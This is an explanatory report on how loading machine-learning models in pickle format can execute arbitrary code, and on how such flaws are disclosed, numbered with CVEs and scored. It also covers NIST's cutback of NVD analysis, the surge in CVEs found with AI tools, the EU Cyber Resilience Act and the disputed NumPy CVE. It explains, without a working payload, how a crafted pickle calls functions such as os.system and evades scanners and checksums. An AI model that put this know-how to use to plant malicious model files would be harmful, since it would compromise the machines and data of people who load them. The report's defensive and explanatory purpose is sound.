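# Published vulnerabilities in pickle and model-loading code, and how machine-learning libraries disclose and patch them

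## How loading a model can run code

A machine-learning model consists of a large set of numbers, called weights, and a description of the calculation that uses them. Developers save a trained model to one or more files and share them so that other people can use the model without paying to train it again. The largest public collection is on Hugging Face's website, which hosted 2.7 million models in April 2026, according to *PICKLEFUZZER* (Applegate and Kellas, 2026). Before a program can use a downloaded model, a library such as PyTorch or Keras has to read the files and rebuild the model in memory. Programmers call this step loading, or deserialization.

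Many models come in pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. Reading a pickle file executes a small program that can call other functions, including ones that start shell commands or open network connections. Other formats contain no such program, but the library that reads them may follow instructions in the model's configuration, some of which also trigger function calls. Whoever wrote the file can then run code of their choice on someone else's machine, which security engineers call remote code execution (RCE). Researchers have found flaws of this type in PyTorch, Keras, Hugging Face's libraries, the servers that run models for many users, and the scanners that look for malicious files. Each published flaw normally has a public identifier called a CVE, such as CVE-2025-32434.

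### What a saved model contains

The weights take up almost all the space in a model repository. Libraries hold them as tensors, arrays of numbers with any number of dimensions. To run the model, a program also needs its architecture (which layers there are, how large, in what order), which is often in a configuration file in JSON, a plain-text format for names and values. A language model also needs a tokenizer, the vocabulary and rules used to split text into numbered pieces. Some repositories include Python files too, usually because the library has no code for that architecture.

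*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) compares the model formats of five widely used frameworks. Some formats are self-contained, meaning that one function call restores the whole model, while others hold only weights or only a configuration, and the programmer has to supply the rest. The paper also distinguishes code-based formats, which save Python objects directly, from data-based formats, which describe the model declaratively. PyTorch's format is code-based because it saves models with pickle. The current Keras format is a ZIP archive built around a JSON description of the model. scikit-learn, a library for older statistical methods, has traditionally relied on pickle and two closely related libraries, joblib and cloudpickle.

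If a file holds only weights, the library mostly just copies numbers into arrays that the program has already set up. For a self-contained file, it must also find the right Python class for each layer, construct an object with the right settings and attach the weights. In a data-based format, the library's own code does this using class names from the configuration, while a pickle file contains instructions that do it. In both cases, text in the downloaded file selects code that will run. Much of a format's security depends on how much code that text can select from, which is almost unlimited in a pickle.

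### The pickle machine

Comments in Python's source code describe a pickle as a program for a simple virtual machine. The program is a sequence of opcodes, short instructions that sometimes carry data. The machine executes each opcode once, in order, until it reaches one named STOP. There are no loops, conditions or arithmetic. The machine keeps its working objects on a stack, where opcodes add and remove objects only at the top. It keeps objects that it will need again in a numbered store called the memo. When the machine reaches STOP, the object on top of the stack is the result.

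Most opcodes do simple things, such as pushing a number or a string onto the stack or gathering the top few objects into a list. That is enough for Python's basic types, but pickle has no special opcode for a date, a tensor or a neural-network layer. It builds such objects by importing a class or function by name and calling it. `GLOBAL` and `STACK_GLOBAL` take the name of a module and the name of something in it, import that thing and put it on the stack. `REDUCE` takes a function and its arguments off the stack, calls the function and pushes the result. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* lists these three opcodes as the threat. Two others can also call Python code. `NEWOBJ` creates an instance of a class, and `BUILD` fills in an object's attributes, if necessary by calling one of the object's methods.

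The function is chosen when someone saves the object. A Python class can define a method named `__reduce__`, which pickle calls during saving. According to the Python Software Foundation's *pickle* documentation, the method normally returns a function (or a class) and a tuple, Python's fixed list, of arguments, with up to four optional extras for restoring the object's state. Pickle writes the function's name and the arguments into the file, and `REDUCE` calls the function on loading. This can be useful: *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a library whose tensor class returns a function that reads weights from disk, so that loading the pickle fetches the weights. But the format does not require the function to be related to the object, so an attacker can define a class whose `__reduce__` returns an unrelated function, or write the opcodes by hand.

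Pickle stores functions by name, without their code, so a function must already exist on the machine that loads the file. Attackers can use `os.system`, which comes with every Python installation and passes a line of text to the operating system as a command. Python's own documentation includes a tiny hand-written pickle that uses it to print a greeting. Pickle has no loops or conditions, but a pickle file can call built-in functions such as `eval` and `exec`, which accept Python code as text. Even an import without a call can run code, because Python runs a module's top-level code the first time it imports the module.

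Python's developers have long known that unpickling can be unsafe. Up to version 2.2, Python's loader checked whether a function was marked as safe for unpickling. The developers removed this check in version 2.3, released in 2003. They explained in the source comments that nobody had done enough security analysis to guarantee that pickles from untrusted sources would load safely, and that no use justified the work. The documentation now warns readers never to unpickle data that could have come from an untrusted source. Machine-learning libraries adopted the format anyway because it could save nearly any Python object with one line of code.

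### A date, opcode by opcode

Pickle uses this mechanism for harmless objects too, such as dates. Suppose a program pickles the date 14 March 2025. In Python's standard code for dates, `__reduce__` returns the date class and a four-byte argument. The first two bytes encode the year (7 × 256 + 233 = 2025), the third the month and the fourth the day, giving 7, 233, 3, 14. In version 4 of the format, the default from Python 3.8 to 3.13, the file is 43 bytes long and loads as follows.

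| Opcode | What the machine does | Stack afterwards (top at right) |
|---|---|---|
| `PROTO` 4 | Reads the format version | empty |
| `FRAME` 32 | Reads the length of the block that follows | empty |
| `SHORT_BINUNICODE` "datetime" | Pushes a string | "datetime" |
| `SHORT_BINUNICODE` "date" | Pushes a string | "datetime", "date" |
| `STACK_GLOBAL` | Takes both strings, imports the module `datetime` and pushes its class `date` | class `date` |
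| `SHORT_BINBYTES` 7, 233, 3, 14 | Pushes four bytes | class `date`, four bytes |
| `TUPLE1` | Wraps the bytes as a list of one argument | class `date`, argument list |
| `REDUCE` | Calls `date` with that argument | the date 2025-03-14 |
| `STOP` | Returns the top object | empty |

The table leaves out six `MEMOIZE` opcodes, which copy objects into the memo and change nothing else here. Only two strings and four bytes of data are specific to dates. If those strings named another module and function, `STACK_GLOBAL` would import that function and `REDUCE` would call it, and the machine would never check whether the result was a date. A pickled PyTorch model works the same way, with many more imports and calls.

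### Why a checksum or a look at the weights is not enough

A checksum is a short number computed from a file's bytes. If a download's checksum matches the published one, the file did not change on the way. This check catches a damaged download or a swapped file, but not a malicious model that its own publisher uploaded, because that checksum will match too. Python's documentation suggests a stronger check, signing the data with `hmac`, which uses a secret key to show that the file came from a holder of the key and that nobody has altered it since. A signed pickle can still call `os.system`, so the signature helps only if the signer is trustworthy.

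Inspecting the weights fails for a different reason. The pickle program builds the weights, so with the normal loader a user can inspect them only after the program has run, when any harmful call has already happened. The weights may also look normal. The pickle machine returns only the object on top of the stack at the end, so a pickle can make a call, discard the result, and then build valid weights for a model that works as described.

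A pickle file can run code even when it fails to load. Karlo Zanki of the security company ReversingLabs, quoted in CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable pickles*, explained that Python interprets opcodes as it reads them and does not first check that the whole file is valid. If a file breaks off in the middle, its opening instructions can therefore run before the error occurs.

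Python's *pickletools* module prints a pickle's opcodes, much as in the table above, without executing them. The output shows which names the pickle imports, and someone must then decide whether those names belong there. Kellas and colleagues did this for a popular model from the language library flair, which finds names in English text, after Hugging Face's scanner had marked some of its imports as suspicious. They concluded that the model was harmless after going through its operations by hand and then through flair's source code, which few users will do for every download.

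### Limiting what a file can do

One remedy is an allow-list, a fixed list of functions that a pickle may use. When an opcode imports something by name, Python's loader looks it up through a method named `find_class`. A programmer can replace this method with one that raises an error for any name not on the list. The example in Python's documentation allows five built-in types, including `range` and `set`, and rejects `os.system` and `eval`. PyTorch's weights-only mode applies the same idea, with a list suited to tensors. Scanners mostly use a list of forbidden functions instead, so they miss dangerous functions that aren't on it.

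An allow-list can permit too much or block functions that models need. Applegate and Kellas cite earlier work by Huang and colleagues, who found insecure custom loaders in 25% of the projects they studied. Even with a careful list, an attacker could combine the permitted functions in unexpected ways, although Kellas and colleagues knew of no attack that had done so. They also examined 1,426 popular repositories whose models came only as pickle, and in 219 of them (15.4%) at least one model needed a function missing from PyTorch's default list. Such a model fails to load until someone extends the list or turns off the restriction. The developers of flair turned it off in their library. The study's tool, PickleBall, derives a separate list for each library from the library's source code.

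Another remedy is a format that has no instructions for importing or calling code, such as safetensors, which Hugging Face released in September 2022. A safetensors file starts with a header that gives the name, number type, shape and position of each tensor. The rest is raw numbers, which the loader copies into arrays. Kellas and colleagues note that the format has been through independent security audits and count it as secure.

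Safetensors files are safe because they contain only tensors and plain metadata. The architecture therefore has to come from somewhere else, such as a configuration file or Python code in the same repository, and a library can still run code while handling those. Digregorio and colleagues argue that the file format alone cannot guarantee safe loading. They examined frameworks that offered sharing of complete models and advertised security features, and found six previously unknown vulnerabilities, all of which allowed an attacker to run arbitrary code. Pickle files also tend to reappear alongside safetensors. Kellas and colleagues found fine-tuned versions of Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 that included an extra pickle file with the training settings, although the original developers had released the models in safetensors.

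The remaining option is to accept that code may run and to load the model where it can do little damage, such as in a virtual machine or a container without passwords, private data or network access. Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions that also hosts models, relies mainly on the isolation of its online notebooks, according to Digregorio and colleagues, and documents no scanning of the models that users upload. Isolation works for any format and needs no list of functions. However, harmful code still runs and can reach whatever the isolated process can, which in practice often includes the user's data. Isolation must also continue after loading, because a pickle can replace one of the model's methods with a harmful function that runs only when the program first uses the model.

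### What the attacker needs

Most reports of these flaws assume an attacker who can write a model file and get a victim to load it. Kellas and colleagues assume that the attacker controls the pickle, while the library that loads it is genuine and unaltered. They exclude attacks that change the weights to corrupt a model's answers, since these do not run code. An attacker might upload a model under a name that resembles a popular one, or take over an existing account, and then wait for someone to download the file. Once the file loads, its code has the same permissions as the program that loaded it, which on a researcher's workstation can include access to cloud credentials and unpublished data. Malicious pickles on Hugging Face have collected information about victims' machines, stolen credentials and opened reverse shells, which are connections that let an outsider type commands. Kellas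 and colleagues cite one study in which the rate of malicious uploads grew fivefold in a year.

An attacker who can send data to a server is in a stronger position than one who needs a user to load a malicious model. Some programs use pickle to pass messages between machines. If such a program unpickles whatever arrives at a network port, an attacker who can connect to that port can run code at a time of their choosing, without anyone loading a model. The advice to load only trusted models makes sense for users, even if people ignore it, because they can decline to load a stranger's file. A server's operator doesn't decide whether to accept each message, so protection has to come from the server's code or from a network that keeps strangers out.

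### How common pickle still is

The best figures on pickle use come from the PickleBall study by Kellas and colleagues, which measured file formats on Hugging Face at ten points over about two years, counting only repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. At the last point, in March 2025, 44.9% of these popular repositories contained at least one pickle file. The 16,661 popular repositories were roughly 1% of the models on the site, so the percentage describes what people download and may not hold for rarely downloaded models. Kellas and colleagues identified formats by file extension, counting `.bin`, `.pt` and `.pkl` files, among others, as pickle. They acknowledge that an extension suggests but does not prove what a file contains.

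Applegate and Kellas, using the same measurements, report that monthly downloads of repositories containing any pickle file rose from 500 million to 2.1 billion in the two years to March 2025. This figure includes downloads where nobody opened the pickle. About 1.7 billion of these downloads were from repositories that also offered a safetensors version, and a program that loads the safetensors file never executes the pickle. The number of repositories above the 1,000-download threshold also grew during the study, from 2,296 to 16,661, so pickle downloads would have risen even if pickle had lost share to other formats.

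In March 2025, repositories that offered their models only as pickle, with no safetensors alternative, had more than 400 million monthly downloads. They included 29 of the 100 most downloaded models on the site.

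## How a flaw is reported, numbered and recorded

Most users of a machine-learning library learn of a flaw in it through an alert from a tool that compares the packages in their project with a database of known vulnerabilities. The database entry is usually a copy of an advisory, a notice that describes the flaw, the affected versions and the fix. The advisory is based on a private report that may be months old, and details can change or disappear between the report and the alert.

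### From private report to alert

People who find a flaw usually report it privately to the library's maintainers and keep the details secret until a fix exists or an agreed deadline passes. Security engineers call this coordinated disclosure. Publishing an attack earlier would show it to criminals before users have a fixed version to install.

The source code for PyTorch, Keras and Hugging Face's libraries is on GitHub, which has tools for reporting, numbering and recording flaws. GitHub's *What to do when you receive a vulnerability report* advises maintainers to switch on private vulnerability reporting, a form that sends reports to them instead of the public bug tracker. Maintainers then work on the problem in a draft advisory, request a CVE identifier and publish the advisory. They can write the fix in a temporary private copy of the code, since a change to the public copy could reveal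 the flaw.

Before fixing anything, the maintainers check whether the attack works and whether it violates the library's security guarantees. This step, called triage, can be contentious for pickle because a maintainer can reasonably answer some reports by pointing to the warning in Python's documentation about untrusted files.

A CVE identifier consists of a year and a serial number. Only CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) may assign one, and GitHub's *How to request a change to a CVE record* gives their total as over 400. Each has a published scope, such as all the products of one company. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August 2026, the CNA with the most appropriate scope, often the product's maker, gets the first opportunity to assign the number. Flaws outside every other scope go to CNAs of last resort, including MITRE,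 the American non-profit that also acts as the programme's secretariat.

GitHub is a CNA too, and usually reviews a maintainer's request for a CVE number within 72 hours. Requesting a number does not publish the advisory, so maintainers can get one while still writing the fix. Until the CNA publishes the details, the public sees only that someone has reserved the number. GitHub's staff also edit the request to fit the CVE programme's rules, according to its *Why you shouldn’t fear requesting a CVE for your open source project* (2022).

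After a CVE record is published, other databases copy it. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by the standards agency NIST, takes in every CVE. The Python Packaging Authority keeps a database, with identifiers that begin with PYSEC, for packages on PyPI, the site Python programmers install libraries from. GitHub's identifiers begin with GHSA. GitLab maintains its own collection. OSV (Open Source Vulnerabilities), a service started by Google, gathers records from many databases into one format.

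GitHub staff normally have to check an advisory and link it to a particular package before Dependabot, GitHub's alert service, can notify projects that use the package. *Characterizing and Modeling the GitHub Security Advisories Review Pipeline* (Segal, Segal and colleagues, 2026) reports that GitHub's database held 288,604 advisories in August 2025, of which 23,563 (about 8%) had passed this review. The share is low partly because many of the other advisories concern software outside the package systems that GitHub supports.

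Segal and colleagues also found that GitHub reviewed advisories faster when maintainers wrote them on GitHub than when they first came from NVD. A library that publishes its own advisory there can therefore expect its users to get alerts sooner. Some of the difference may arise because projects that write their own advisories are better run. According to Help Net Security's *In GitHub’s advisory pipeline, some advisories move faster than others*, nearly 70% of the repositories with advisories written on GitHub had an explicit security policy, compared with about 40% of those with advisories from NVD.

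### Where finders send their reports

GitHub's private form is the simplest way to report a flaw in an open-source library. The maintainers handle the report, and GitHub assigns a CVE number if they ask for one. Some companies prefer to receive reports at their own security address. NVIDIA, which makes the Triton inference server, is a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) for its own products, so it assigns the numbers for flaws in Triton. A company or project that isn't a CNA has to ask a CNA for a number.

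Huntr used to be a third route for reporting flaws. It began in 2020 as a bug-bounty platform, a site where finders earn money for valid reports. Protect AI, a machine-learning security company, bought it in 2023 and restricted it to AI software. Huntr was also a CNA and, according to Protect AI, had quickly become the fifth largest in the world.

Huntr joined Palo Alto Networks, a large security company, in July 2025. It stopped taking new reports about open-source software on 30 June 2026 and locked existing ones on 31 July. Any report that its staff had not fully processed by then stays private and earns no bounty. Unless the finder reports the flaw elsewhere, it gets no advisory or CVE, and users of the software get no alert. Huntr said the burden of triage on maintainers was a major reason for the change, and recommended that projects move to GitHub's advisories.

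The platform now runs contests in which participants attack AI systems it controls. Its programme for flaws in model file formats still accepts ordinary reports, though the platform plans to turn it into a contest eventually. Finders can therefore still earn a bounty there for a new way to run code from a model file, but not for an ordinary web flaw in a machine-learning tool.

The Zero Day Initiative, run by the security company Trend Micro, also pays researchers for reports. It passes the details to the software's maker, normally allows the maker 120 days, and assigns CVE numbers itself. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, pays nothing, but helps when a finder gets no answer or when one flaw affects several makers. It too is a CNA, and its usual limit is 45 days.

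GitHub's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) for open source projects* (2022) gives 90 days as the industry standard for disclosure when finders work directly with an open-source project. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, uses the same limit in its *Outbound Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*. Under this policy, a project that replies within 21 days has 90 days from the first notice before the details become public, or less if it releases a fix earlier. The CVE Program sets no deadline. Maintainers don't have to write a patch by the deadline, so users may learn of a flaw that they have no way to fix.

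### What counts as a flaw, and what "disputed" means

A CVE shows that a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) accepted a flaw as real, and the programme's rules leave CNAs considerable judgement. The CVE Program defines a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of data or systems. If a product's maker decides that a vulnerability exists, other CNAs should agree, but this rule does not require them to accept a maker's denial.

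Under the rules, CNAs should count insecure default settings as vulnerabilities, particularly when their effects would surprise users, but may decide otherwise if the default is well documented and widely known. They should not count a well-documented change that an authorised user makes to the default. One CNA could therefore assign a CVE for a library that loads pickles by default while another refuses, depending on how well known each thinks the danger is. The case for a CVE is weaker if a user must first turn off a documented protection.

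Under another rule, CNAs should not treat a bypass of a security tool's inherently imperfect detection method as a vulnerability, unless the method is fundamentally ineffective or the tool has a specific flaw in how it applies the method. Picklescan, a widely used scanner that searches model files for forbidden function names, is an imperfect detector of this kind, yet it has received a batch of CVEs.

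When people disagree about a published record, the CVE Program can tag it "disputed". The number remains valid and the record stays public, whereas a rejected record should no longer be used. *CVE Records States and Tags*, a CVE Program podcast episode with three board members, discusses how the tag can be temporary or indefinite. It may stay for years if neither side gives way. Disagreement about severity alone is not a ground for contesting a CVE. GitHub advises a maintainer who finds a score too high to raise this with the CNA that assigned the number.

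An older edition of the CVE Program's *CVE Record Dispute Policy* allowed a CNA of last resort to publish a record tagged as disputed even when the evidence did not clearly prove that a vulnerability existed. The policy also required each party to write down its reasons. Disputed records are rare. runZero's *All American CVE Rejects* counted 126 among 31,103 records for 2023, or 0.4%. It also counted 603 rejected records, of which 517 had never been public and 17 had been disputed first.

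A dispute can also end in a new record. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* describe a case in which a researcher reported a flaw in open-source software to the responsible CNA, which did not agree that it was a vulnerability. A second CNA sided with the researcher, raised the dispute with MITRE, and eventually published the record itself.

### One flaw in several databases

CVE-2025-32434 is a flaw in PyTorch that lets a malicious model run code even when the user loads it in weights-only mode. Ji'an Zhou found it, and GitHub assigned the CVE number. The flaw became public on 18 April 2025. GitHub's advisory appeared at 15:19 UTC, the CVE record at 15:48 and the NVD entry at 16:15, though the three versions differ.

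OSV has three records of the same flaw. *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6* (2025) reproduces GitHub's advisory, including the finder's first-person description. *PYSEC-2025-41* (2025) holds the Python database's version, which is worded more neutrally. *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) comes from the CVE Program's data. GitLab has two pages titled *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), one for the package `torch` and one for `pytorch`.

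| Record | Filed under | Severity | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub advisory | PyPI package `torch` | 9.3 (CVSS 4.0) | Fixed in 2.6.0 |
| Python database | PyPI package `torch` | 9.8 (CVSS 3.1) | Fixed in 2.6.0 |
| OSV record from CVE data | PyTorch's source repository | 9.3 (CVSS 4.0) | Fixed in 2.6.0 |
| GitLab, first page | PyPI package `torch` | 9.8 (CVSS 3.1) | Upgrade to 2.6.0 |
| GitLab, second page | PyPI package `pytorch` | 9.8 (CVSS 3.1) | "there is no solution available yet" |

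The last row is wrong for anyone who uses PyTorch. On PyPI, PyTorch's name is `torch`. The package called `pytorch` is a placeholder with a message to install `torch` instead, and it has no version 2.6.0. GitLab's second page probably lists no fix because the placeholder has no fixed release. Few projects will receive a false alert, because almost nobody depends on the placeholder. But someone who searches GitLab's site for PyTorch by its ordinary name can find a page that lists no fix for a flaw PyTorch's developers have already fixed. The page still listed no fix in May 2026, more than a year after the advisory.

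The duplicate may have come from the way NVD names products. NVD uses a naming scheme called CPE, in which this product is `pytorch` from the supplier `linuxfoundation`. The OSV record also contains that name. A program that turned CPE names into package names would produce GitLab's second entry, though GitLab does not explain the entry's source.

GitHub and the Python database both list 38 affected releases, from 1.0.0 to 2.5.1. PyTorch only introduced weights-only mode in 1.13, so the flaw as described can't exist in the releases before that. The records give no starting version, so every release before the fix counts as affected. The mistake does no harm here, because those earlier releases load pickles with no restriction. The OSV record built from CVE data lists no PyPI package, only labels from PyTorch's source repository, including test builds and pre-release versions of 2.6.0, so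 a tool that searches by package name needs the GitHub or Python record to find the flaw.

Most of the records also contain the code CWE-502, which stands for "Deserialization of Untrusted Data" in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a catalogue of the types of mistake that lead to vulnerabilities. Thousands of flaws can share a CWE number, unlike a CVE number, which identifies one flaw in one product. The Python record doesn't include CWE-502, so a search of that database for the code would miss this flaw.

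### How to read a severity score

CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, rates severity from 0 to 10, and scores of 9.0 or higher count as critical. FIRST, an international association of security response teams, maintains the system. Databases often store the score as a string of abbreviations. In the Python record for this flaw, the string starts with the version, `CVSS:3.1`, followed by eight short codes separated by slashes, each describing one aspect of the flaw.

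| Field | Question | Answer here | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| `AV:N` | Where can the attacker be? | Anywhere on the network | 0.85 |
| `AC:L` | How complex is the attack? | Low: it needs no special conditions | 0.77 |
| `PR:N` | What access must the attacker already have? | None | 0.85 |
| `UI:N` | Does someone else have to do something? | No | 0.85 |
| `S:U` | Does the damage cross into a separately protected system? | No | none |
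| `C:H` | How much confidential data is exposed? | Potentially all of it | 0.56 |
| `I:H` | How much data can the attacker change? | Potentially all of it | 0.56 |
| `A:H` | Can the attacker make the system unavailable? | Yes, completely | 0.56 |

The score is the sum of a value for ease of attack and a value for impact. Ease of attack is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85, or about 3.89. Impact is 6.42 × (1 − 0.44³), or about 5.87, where 0.44 is 1 minus the weight 0.56. The sum is about 9.76, which is rounded up to 9.8 under the scoring rules.

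The value given for `UI` is debatable, because an attacker who uploads a malicious model to a public site has to wait for someone to load it, and that looks like an action by another person. If the string had `UI:R`, for "required", the weight would fall from 0.85 to 0.62 and the score to 8.8, which is high but not critical. FIRST advises assuming a reasonable worst case when scoring a library. For PyTorch, this could be a web service that automatically loads any model a stranger sends, so nobody else has to act. A researcher who only loads models from colleagues faces a smaller risk than either score suggests.

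CVSS 4.0 uses similar questions, but adds one about conditions that must hold for an attack to work and replaces the question about scope with three about damage to other systems. The score comes from a table of ranked combinations instead of the formula above. GitHub chose the most serious option for every question about the attack and the affected system, and "none" for damage to other systems. The result is 9.3, the highest score in version 4.0 for a flaw confined to one system. The equivalent maximum in version 3.1 is 9.8, so the two scores reflect the same judgement on different scales. However, a company that gave priority to anything above 9.5 would act on GitLab's entry and put GitHub's aside.

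The 9.8 score probably came from NVD. Until April 2026, NIST's staff scored every CVE themselves, even when the CNA had already supplied a score. The Python record's publication time also matches the NVD entry's to the second, which suggests that the Python database copied the entry.

### NIST stops analysing most records

NIST's analysts used to add a severity score and a list of affected products to each CVE record, a process the agency calls enrichment. On 15 April 2026, NIST (2026) announced that it would no longer attempt this for every record. Submissions had risen by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and in the first three months of 2026 they were nearly a third higher than a year before. The agency enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but still fell behind. Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026)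 quotes Harold Booth, a computer scientist at NIST, who told a conference that "our ability to keep up is just not there".

NIST now gives priority to three classes of flaw: those in the US government's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, those in software that the federal government uses, and those in critical software as defined by a 2021 executive order (The Hacker News, 2026). The order's definition covers software that runs with elevated privileges, has privileged access to networks or computing resources, controls access to data, or operates outside normal trust boundaries with elevated access. All other records still appear in NVD, but NIST has not scheduled them for analysis. It moved the unenriched backlog from before March 2026 into the same unscheduled category, except for flaws known to be exploited, which it had always handled first.

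VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, estimated that NIST had enriched only 14,000 of the CVEs numbered for 2025, about 32%. NIST's figure of nearly 42,000 counts all the work its analysts did that year, which presumably included many records with older numbers. The lower figure is more relevant to a library with a new flaw, and it suggests that many new records were already waiting without enrichment before NIST made this official.

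A typical machine-learning library does not run with elevated privileges or control access to data, so it fits the executive order's definition poorly. PyTorch may qualify under the second class because federal laboratories train models. A small package for saving or scanning models is less likely to qualify that way. It could still qualify under the first class, but only after attackers had used the flaw.

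If a library falls outside all three, its CVE still has a number and whatever the CNA wrote. The only score is the CNA's, and if the CNA gave none, the record has no score. VulnCheck counted about 10,000 CVEs from 2025 without one. The record also lacks the product name that NIST would have added, so a scanner that matches CPE names may not connect the flaw to the library. Scanners that match PyPI package names through GitHub, OSV or the Python database do not have this problem. A complete GitHub advisory, with the right package name and versions, is therefore more useful to a maintainer than it used to be.

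Even for software in the priority classes, NIST no longer routinely adds its own score when the CNA has supplied one. If someone reported CVE-2025-32434 today, GitHub's 9.3 would probably be its only score. Having a single score would remove one source of confusion, but also a second review that might catch a mistake. Users can email NIST to request an analysis or a score, and the agency handles requests as its resources allow.

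### Twice as many CVEs, and few attacks

Forecasters repeatedly underestimated the number of CVEs in 2026. In February, FIRST predicted about 50,000 for the year, and by mid-year APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) reported a revised figure of roughly 66,000. Google's researchers counted 5,045 disclosures in January and 10,740 in August, according to Greig's *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month as AI fuels exploitation* (2026). By September, experts expected 96,000 CVEs for the year. The total passed 100,000 in mid-November, more than double the number for all of 2025, according to VulnCheck figures reported in Loupia's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026).

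VulnCheck told Loupia that researchers had found most of these flaws with the help of AI, but far fewer can be traced to it. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, a VulnCheck study of the first half of the year, Garrity (2026) identified 1,061 flaws explicitly credited to AI-assisted work. Many finders do not record which tools they used, so the true share is hard to establish. Writing about Google's research in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, Markovic (2026) reports that half of the flaws discovered by AI lead to remote code execution, the same outcome as a malicious pickle.

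Attackers have so far used few of them. Garrity compared the number of newly exploited flaws in VulnCheck's records with the number of CVEs published in the same period. The ratio of exploited flaws to CVEs fell from 2.7% in the second half of 2023 to 1.4% in the first half of 2026, mainly because the number of CVEs grew much faster. Attackers had used 14 (1.3%) of the 1,061 flaws whose discovery was credited to AI. They exploited about 200 CVEs within 31 days of publication, roughly as many as in the same period of the two previous years. Evidence of attacks often surfaces late, so these figures will rise somewhat.

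VulnCheck may miss attacks through model files because it gathers part of its evidence from vulnerable servers that it places on the internet as bait. A malicious model that runs on a researcher's laptop would not contact those servers. Garrity did find 28 exploited flaws in AI products, including model-building tools and gateways to AI services. Attackers broke into Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, to steal credentials and install software that mines cryptocurrency.

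Every report takes maintainers time, whether or not anyone exploits the flaw. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which uses its Claude Mythos model to look for flaws, and Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. By May it had reported 530 serious bugs to maintainers, who had patched 75, according to eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws*. The number of patches was low partly because the usual 90 days had not yet passed. Some maintainers asked for a slower pace.

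Five months into the project, VulnCheck counted 202 fixed findings across 113 projects in Anthropic's public ledger. That was fewer than the number of withdrawn and duplicate findings. VulnCheck questioned Anthropic's claim that 91.4% of the findings were genuine. A duplicate can still describe a real flaw, so the comparison is a better measure of wasted effort than of accuracy.

People who handle CVEs professionally described similar strain at a forum the CVE Program (2026) held in July. They mentioned duplicate reports, false positives and AI-written submissions so long that a real finding was hard to pick out. Daniel Larson of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, said that AI tools were finding flaws in dependencies and abandoned projects where it was unclear who should assign the CVE. Other speakers were less worried. Jerry Gamblin, who forecasts CVE numbers, argued that the programme exists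 to name flaws, and that a longer list does not by itself mean more danger. Participants also said AI helped them draft reports and CVE descriptions faster.

### Reporting duties in the European Union

Nearly all of the process described so far is voluntary. Since 11 September 2026, however, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers that sell products with digital components in the EU to report vulnerabilities in those products when they learn that attackers are actively exploiting them. Manufacturers must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available. The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Severe security incidents have their own reporting schedule.

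The duty does not cover flaws that nobody has exploited, so most CVEs in model-loading code fall outside it. The act also does not require anyone to request a CVE.

The act also has lighter rules for open-source software. Volunteers who publish a library outside any commercial activity have no reporting duty. Foundations and similar bodies that provide sustained support for open-source software intended for commercial use count as "open-source software stewards". They must report an exploited vulnerability only to the extent that they take part in developing the product, and authorities cannot fine them for breaking the act.

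A company that builds PyTorch into a product and sells it in the EU counts as an ordinary manufacturer. If attackers exploit the product through a flaw in PyTorch, the company must report the flaw, even though other people wrote the code. From December 2027, a manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in an open-source component must also tell the component's maintainers and share the code for any fix it has written.

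## NumPy, scikit-learn and MLflow: CVEs for documented behaviour

Some CVEs in scientific Python packages describe functions that behave as documented. The documentation warns that loading a pickle can run code, and someone reports this behaviour as a vulnerability. Maintainers tend to think the user ignored a warning, while reporters think the function is dangerous and that many people call it without knowing the risk.

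### NumPy changes a default

Most scientific Python software uses NumPy for arrays of numbers, and `numpy.load` reads arrays from files. NumPy saves plain numerical arrays as raw bytes, but it uses pickle for arrays that hold arbitrary Python objects. Until 2019 `numpy.load` accepted both by default, so opening a file that was supposed to contain only measurements could run code. Users could prevent this by setting `allow_pickle` to False, but they had to know that the option existed.

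On 16 January 2019, the GitHub user nanshihui reported the behaviour on NumPy's public bug tracker. MITRE published CVE-2019-6446 the same day, before the developers had a fix. In *NumPy arbitrary code execution vulnerability*, written for the security company Snyk in February, Denbraver (2019) accepted that people might load pickled arrays from trusted sources but called it bad practice to allow this by default. Denbraver knew of no attacks, though an attack would have needed little technical knowledge.

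On NumPy's bug tracker, one participant objected to calling this a vulnerability, since the function was "working as documented and designed". Another called the CVE largely bogus, but agreed that it would have been better for NumPy to load object arrays only on request, and said the default existed for historical reasons. When a Fedora Linux packager asked what to do, a participant explained that a CVE number puts distributions under pressure to act whether or not there is a bug, because their customers expect it and vulnerability-tracking tools allow for little nuance.

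A user with several years' experience of NumPy replied that the behaviour was merely documented and asked for a big red warning, and the developers added a warning. The user had a point, because the name `pickle.load` shows that the function uses pickle, whereas someone who calls `numpy.load` wants an array and may never have stored a Python object in one. Whether a default surprises users also matters under the CVE Program's rule on insecure defaults, and this default probably surprised many.

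MITRE added the "disputed" note on 25 February, according to the change history in NVD's *CVE-2019-6446*. The stated reason is that the behaviour might have legitimate uses, such as loading object arrays from trusted and authenticated sources. Almost any function that loads pickles could have such uses, and they do not explain why loading pickles should be the default.

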